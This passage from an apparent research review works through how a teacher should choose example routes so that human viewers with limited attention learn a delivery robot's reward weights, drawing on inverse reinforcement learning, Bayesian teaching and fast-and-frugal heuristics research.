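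As in value-guided construal, V(C) is the average reward that a plan made with only those objects really earns, and n(C) is their number. A negative λ means that the driver tends to ignore that kind of object. The probability of a route is then

P(route) = sum over C of P(C) × P(route | C)

The method tries different values of λ and keeps those that make the driver's observed routes most probable.

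In a made-up example, keeping an ice patch in mind gains a driver 3 points on average, minus 1 for the effort. An unbiased driver would notice the ice 88% of the time, while a driver with a bias of λ_ice = −10 would almost never notice it. But if overlooking a parked car would lose the driver 60 points, even a bias of −50 would make no visible difference, because the driver would still keep the car in mind. The researchers found this pattern when they tried to recover the biases of 1,000 simulated drivers, with good estimates for ice and cones and worse ones for parked cars.

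They also tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain an inattentive driver by assuming that the driver likes ice. It couldn't in the scene they chose. The simulated driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the best reward-based imitation was more erratic and mostly crossed only one. Overlooking something and valuing it differently can therefore lead to different behavior, and a teacher needs that difference to tell them apart.

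To use the method on observers, a teacher would have to apply it to the routes that viewers predict, not to the robot's own. The main obstacle is that Banerjee and colleagues assume they know the driver's reward, whereas the teacher doesn't know what a viewer believes about the robot's weights. The limited-attention observer model can fill this gap by working out what a viewer with each attention set S would have learned:

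P(answers | S) = sum over w of P(w | examples, S) × P(answers | w, S)

Multiplying this by P(S) and rescaling gives an updated probability for each attention set.

Suppose a viewer has seen examples E and F. Under exact inference, a viewer who attends to every feature believes that m = 3, and one who tracks only mud and steps believes that m = 1. The teacher then shows the viewer two maps that look like E but have one mud patch, a two-step detour and no station. The viewer predicts the muddy route both times. If both attention sets were equally likely at first, and people answer according to their beliefs 90% of the time, the probability that this viewer tracks only mud and steps rises to 99%.

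That number depends on which explanations the teacher considers. A copier would also predict the muddy route, because the robot drove through mud in E. If the teacher considers all three explanations equally likely at first, the same two answers leave copying and limited attention at about 50% each. A third map that looks like E, but has four mud patches and a two-step detour, would distinguish the two. The viewer who believes m = 1 would take the detour, while the copier would still drive through the mud.

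A real application would need many more answers. In a simulator based on recorded traffic, the method needed at least 80 routes from each simulated driver, or about 12 minutes of driving. The method also assumes that drivers keep the same objects in mind throughout a route, but a viewer drawing a route may notice a station halfway through.

An easier first test on people would be to give viewers the true weights and ask them to predict routes without any lesson. The reward would then be known, as the method requires, and wrong predictions would indicate which features viewers overlook during the test. Arithmetic mistakes would also look like inattention, so the maps should need only small sums.

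## When coverage teaches better than full Bayesian updating

A teacher usually has to choose examples without knowing which features a viewer attends to, because finding out takes more test items than fit in an ordinary lesson. The teacher can assume full Bayesian updating and pick the examples that would teach such a viewer fastest, or it can cover the features one at a time. To compare these strategies, we have to separate whether viewers follow Bayes' rule from whether the teacher models them correctly.

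A mud-tracker who watches E and F, the two examples in which mud, recharging and steps all differ, applies Bayes' rule correctly but becomes certain that m = 1 because they leave recharging out of their sum. The teacher made the error by assuming they would count it. Conversely, someone who copies the most similar example isn't using Bayes' rule at all, but a teacher who knows this can still choose good examples for them.

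A teacher can also apply Bayesian reasoning to its own uncertainty about viewers. It gives each attention set S a probability, works out what a viewer with that set would believe after each possible lesson, and picks the lesson with the highest

average score = sum over S of P(S) × P(w* | examples, S)

If the most effective lesson consists of one-feature examples, coverage is the best Bayesian choice. It outperforms teaching that assumes every observer attends to every feature, but it doesn't outperform Bayesian reasoning in general.

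### Scoring a mixed audience

The constructed examples show when this happens. As before, there are nine equally likely pairs of values, and the true pair is m = 3 and r = 3.5. A and B trade mud against steps, and C and D trade recharging against steps. Suppose a share p of the audience attends to everything, and the rest split evenly between mud-trackers and recharge-trackers. All viewers use exact inference with the visible-change rule, so they skip examples in which the feature they track does not change. A viewer's score is the probability they give to the true pair.

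| Viewer | Share | E and F | A and B | A to D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full attention | p | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Tracks mud and steps | (1 − p)/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Tracks recharging and steps | (1 − p)/2 | 0 | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| Average | | p | 2/9 + p/9 | p + (1 − p)/3 |

E and F leave a viewer with full attention with only the true pair. They leave a mud-tracker with the wrong m and a recharge-tracker with no candidate. The average is therefore p.

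A and B show everyone who tracks mud that m = 3. These viewers still give the true r a probability of only 1/3, so they score 1/3. The recharge-tracker skips both examples and still gives each of the nine pairs 1/9. The average is

p × 1/3 + (1 − p)/2 × 1/3 + (1 − p)/2 × 1/9 = 2/9 + p/9

E and F do better when p is greater than 2/9 + p/9, that is, when p is above 1/4. No other pair from A to F beats both of these pairs at any value of p. With only two examples, teaching one feature fully is better than giving each feature one example. A and C, for instance, split the examples this way and score only 1/6 + p/12, because a single limit leaves two candidates for each value.

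With all four examples from A to D, viewers with full attention learn the true pair. Each of the others learns the value of the feature they track and still assigns probability 1/3 to the true value of the other feature, so the average score is p + (1 − p)/3. This is greater than p unless p = 1, when the two are equal. Viewers who track one feature can't score more than 1/3, so no lesson could do better for this audience.

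For the best average score, a teacher with no idea what p is should choose E and F over the two-example coverage lesson, A and B. The gap between the two lessons' average scores is 8/9 × |p − 1/4|, so showing A and B to an audience with full attention (p = 1) loses 2/3, while showing E and F to an audience with none (p = 0) loses only 2/9. However, A and B leave nobody certain of something false, which may matter more when people have to work safely around the robot.

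If the teacher knew each viewer's attention set, it could show E and F to some, A and B to others, and C and D to the rest. The average would again be p + (1 − p)/3, but each viewer would see two examples instead of four. Melo and Lopes (2021), in *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, studied a similar choice with machine learners that differ from one another. In their simulations, splitting the class always led to perfect teaching, while teaching everyone together took the least effort but was sometimes less effective.

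### How far the numbers depend on exact inference

The cut-off of 1/4 moves if we change the observers slightly. If recharge-trackers dismiss F as a fluke instead of giving up, they still score 1/9 after E and F, and the cut-off falls to 1/5. The softer rule with β = 1 moves it the other way:

| Comparison | Exact inference | Softer rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E and F beat A and B | When p is above 25% | When p is above 39% |
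| E and F, each shown twice, beat A to D | Never | When p is above 43% |

The second row shows that four-example coverage is unbeatable only under exact inference. Under the softer rule, a viewer with full attention assigns the true pair a probability of 25% after seeing A to D, but 45% after seeing E and F twice.

Nobody has measured p for people watching a robot. The 22–28% estimate from Jiang and colleagues' health survey is close to the exact cut-off, but the task was different and the estimate may be too low.

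### A fully Bayesian method from 2025

Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein describe a fully Bayesian way to choose examples in a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), *ToM4AI 2025*. Earlier methods of this kind choose among a fixed list of candidate rewards. Here the viewer can believe in any reward, and the teacher represents their current beliefs by a random sample of rewards that fit what they have seen. The viewer expects the robot to favor actions with higher long-term value, with probabilities proportional to exp(α × value). The usefulness of showing an action is

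P(action | true reward) / average P(action | reward) over the sampled rewards

Suppose the true reward makes an action 90% likely, but the viewer's beliefs make it only 30% likely on average. The usefulness of showing that action is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. If the two probabilities are equal, the usefulness is 1. The method then plans the sequence of actions with the highest total usefulness, giving later actions less weight.

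Choudhury and colleagues report that, in a simulated grid with three goals, a simulated viewer inferred the rewards more accurately from these demonstrations than from those of the baseline methods. They leave testing the method on people and comparing it with existing machine-teaching methods to future work.

The usefulness formula can also rank examples A to F if we treat each map as a single choice and set α to 1. Before the lesson, E is worth 1.31, F is worth 1.15, and the other four are worth between 1.08 and 1.13. After the viewer has seen E, the value of F rises to 2.07, compared with 1.45 for A. The formula therefore picks E and then F, which is the worse pair for a mixed audience with a low p.

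The method tracks uncertainty about the reward, but its simulated viewer attends to every feature. Drawing the sampled beliefs from viewers who attend to different sets of features would bring the method closer to the mixed-audience calculation, and it might then choose one-feature examples by itself.

### What one-feature examples leave open

The nine-pair example makes coverage look better than it is, because limits of 2 and 4 happen to leave only one candidate for each weight. If the weights can take any value, A to D leave every pair between those limits, and these pairs form a square. A recharge outweighs a mud patch in only half of that square.

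Suppose a viewer gets the test item that sets a recharge against a mud patch on two equally long routes. The robot takes the muddy route, but even a viewer who has learned everything possible from A to D can only guess which route it will take.

E and F don't help with this question. They rule out half of the square, but r is still greater than m in exactly half of what remains. The teacher needs a trade-off example that addresses the question, and the simplest is a map with the same choice between equally long routes. The robot's choice there directly shows that r ≥ m.

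One-feature examples could also eventually settle how m and r compare. If the robot crosses three mud patches to save ten steps, m is at most 3.33, and if it walks ten extra steps to recharge three times, r is at least 3.33. But viewers would have to count ten-step detours, whereas the direct comparison requires no counting.

The direct comparison has a disadvantage for people with limited attention. A mud-tracker sees the robot drive into mud for no apparent reason, which no positive m can explain. Adding this comparison to examples A to D would lower the mixed audience's score from p + (1 − p)/3 to p + (1 − p)/6 in the nine-pair version. The teacher should therefore make sure viewers have noticed the station before showing them the comparison.

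The number of direct comparisons also grows quickly with the number of features. With one feature as the yardstick, n features leave (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 pairs of others to compare. That is one pair for the delivery robot, six for a robot with five features and 36 for a robot with ten.

### Conditions that favor each method

As the number of features grows, fewer people will attend to all of them. Suppose each viewer has an 80% chance of noticing each feature other than steps. If there were two of these features, 64% of viewers would notice both. With four, 41% would notice them all, and with nine, 13% would. This favors coverage, but covering two limits for each feature would take four, eight and 18 examples respectively. None of the robot-teaching studies discussed so far varied the number of features. With three features, masking did not significantly improve people's scores.

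The number of examples matters for the same reason. With two examples, coverage teaches better in the constructed case only if full attention is rare, but with four it teaches as well or better under exact inference. In the driving study, the number of examples was almost uncorrelated with scores, but the lessons also differed in other ways. Nobody has compared feature coverage with full-attention lessons at several lengths.

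Coverage is most useful when viewers differ in what they track. If they were all mud-trackers and the teacher knew it, A and B would teach them as much as they could learn, and C and D would add nothing. Vance and colleagues found such differences in category learning, even among people given the same training, but no one has tested whether people watching robots differ in this way.

Features that vary together make coverage harder, because the teacher may have no maps on which only one of them changes. If every station stands behind a mud patch, for example, the robot always gets both or neither, and the pair is worth half a step. A viewer who overlooks stations and concludes that this robot slightly likes mud will predict it correctly wherever the pattern holds, but not at a mud patch without a station. Coverage is therefore worth the effort if the robot will work where the features occur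 separately. The closest human evidence is from a 2021 experiment, in which uncluttered maps that changed little from one to the next improved scores on hard tests, but the experiment did not control which features varied together.

Finally, whether coverage teaches better depends on what people will have to predict. One-feature examples are enough for maps that trade a single feature against steps. If the important decisions trade mud against recharging, the lesson needs examples like E and F or the direct comparison, and viewers must be able to follow them. No study has tested whether feature coverage helps more on the first kind of map than on the second, since Huang and colleagues tested only strategy coverage.

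More informative examples failed to help people in 2021, as we would expect if p were low. Poor memory would produce the same result, so a teacher can't tell from it which side of the cut-off an audience is on.

### Why ignoring information can help

Psychologists have a longer-running debate about whether people can do better by using less information. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed a rule called take-the-best. Suppose someone has to say which of two German cities is larger:

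1. If they have heard of only one of the cities, they choose that one.
2. Otherwise, they think of the most reliable clue, such as whether a city has a team in the top soccer league.
3. If one city has a team and the other is not known to have one, they choose the city with the team and stop.
4. If the clue does not separate the cities, they go on to the next most reliable clue. If they run out of clues, they guess.

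A clue's reliability is the share of comparisons it gets right, counting only those where it separates the two options. The rule never adds clues together, so no number of weaker clues can override a stronger one.

*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) describes a test of take-the-best on 20 real prediction problems, such as house prices and rainfall. Multiple regression, which weighs every clue, fitted the training data best. On new data, take-the-best was more accurate on average than regression, although it looked up fewer than a third of the clues. Its accuracy also came within three percentage points of that of a much more complex Bayesian network.

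One problem was to predict which of two American cities had more homelessness. The most reliable of six clues was rent control, which was right 90% of the time. It correctly ranks Los Angeles above Chicago, which had no rent control, but wrongly ranks New York above Chicago too. Regression can adjust for such cases. But with little data, it also fits its weights to chance patterns in the sample, which leads to mistakes on new cities.

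No weighted sum can beat take-the-best when each clue's weight is larger than all the later weights combined, as with 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The delivery robot's weights don't have this property, since 3.5 is less than 3 + 1, and the number of steps can be large. An observer who checked recharging first, then mud, then steps would predict the robot correctly in A, C and E but not in B, D and F, which is no better than guessing. This happens because the examples in each pair lie on opposite sides of a trade-off.

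People can learn when to use such a rule. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rieskamp and Otto in which participants judged which of two companies was more creditworthy. After 24 pairs without feedback, one group got feedback that mostly agreed with take-the-best, while the other group's feedback mostly agreed with a weighted sum. Choices consistent with take-the-best became more common in the first group and less common in the second. A person who only watches a robot gets no such feedback, so they have less reason to give up a one-feature rule that doesn't work.

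### Simple rules as strong prior beliefs

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) show in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* that take-the-best and tallying, a related rule that counts how many clues favor each option, are both extreme cases of Bayesian inference. They reject the idea that ignoring information is an advantage in itself.

Tallying is easier to explain. Start with a Bayesian version of regression in which we know the direction of each clue but not its weight. Before seeing any data, we expect each weight to be close to zero, with a spread of η. If η is large, the data determine the weights, as in ordinary regression. If η is tiny, the data hardly move them, and the average estimate of every weight approaches

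η × √(2/π), or about 0.8η

Since all the weights are now equal, the option with more clues in its favor wins. For take-the-best, the strong prior instead suppresses information about how clues overlap, so the model follows whichever clue gives the strongest signal.

Parpart and colleagues tested priors of different strengths on the same 20 problems, with training sets of 10, 20 and 115 comparisons where there was enough data. An intermediate prior did best every time. Their analysis of house prices also shows why simple rules can look better than they are. Take-the-best beat regression after 20 training comparisons but lost to it after 100. Ordinary regression also beat tallying when the models knew the direction of each clue in advance.

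*Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2020) also derives simple rules from more general inference, in this case by people with limited mental resources. Its model predicts that people will weight attributes equally when they know only the direction of each attribute, and differently when they lack that knowledge. Three studies of human choices supported the model's predictions.

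These results are a closer parallel for the teacher than for the person watching the robot. Simple rules beat regression when data are scarce and noisy, and the teacher has to estimate what viewers attend to from a few unreliable test answers. A detailed observer model fitted to so little data can be badly wrong. The viewer's examples contain no noise to overfit, because the robot always takes its best path. Coverage is like tallying in that it treats every feature the same, without estimating which ones people track.

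### A better observer model

In principle, a better observer model would remove coverage's advantage. A teacher who knew p and used it in the average score would choose A and B when p is below 1/4 and E and F when it is above, and could never do worse on average than a teacher who always covers features. Parpart and colleagues' argument leads to the same conclusion, since coverage ignores whatever the teacher knows about its viewers.

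In practice, though, teachers rarely know before a lesson what people attend to. In *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) studied machine learners that sort images, and found that the effect of a teacher's mistakes depends on which part of the teacher's model of the learner is wrong. If the teacher's estimates of the learner's initial beliefs are all within 20% of the truth, the learner's error is at most 1.5 times the teacher's target. Mistakes about how fast the learner learns can do more harm. Suppose the teacher thinks each conflicting example cuts the learner's belief in a wrong answer by 90%, but each one cuts it by only half. After two examples, the teacher expects 1% of that belief to remain, but 25% does. For a mistake of any size about learning speed, there are some tasks that leave the learner wrong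 at least half of the time.

In their analysis, errors about features were tolerable if small differences in the features seldom changed how candidate rules classified an image. Overlooking a charging station is a large error because it removes the full value of a recharge from the viewer's sum, so their reassuring result doesn't apply to limited attention.

Devidze and colleagues found that failures in their simulations came mainly from stopping at the wrong time, and they recommend using the learner's actual progress to decide when to stop. *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (Zayanov, Melo and Lopes, 2024) describes earlier algorithms that go further. The teacher starts without knowing how the learner updates its beliefs, and infers the learner's current behavior by watching it act during the lesson. With human learners, each observation would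 be another test item.

A designer who makes one lesson for many people has an easier problem, because they only need to know roughly what share of viewers, p, attend to everything. If careful testing could classify 75 people correctly, the estimate of p would have a standard error of about five percentage points when the true value is 25%. Choosing the wrong lesson when p is close to the cut-off also does little harm. For a single viewer, the teacher could begin with coverage and change the lesson as the viewer's answers come in. This approach is the counterpart of Parpart and colleagues' intermediate prior, but no study has tried it with people.

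A teacher can also try to change what viewers attend to. Haug and colleagues propose telling the learner about missing features, starting with the one that reduces the teaching risk most. If a viewer ignores both mud and recharging, the teacher would mention recharging first, because that leaves a risk of 0.64, compared with 0.74 after mentioning mud. Each person who then starts to track every feature raises p, and once p is high enough, E and F become the better two-example lesson.
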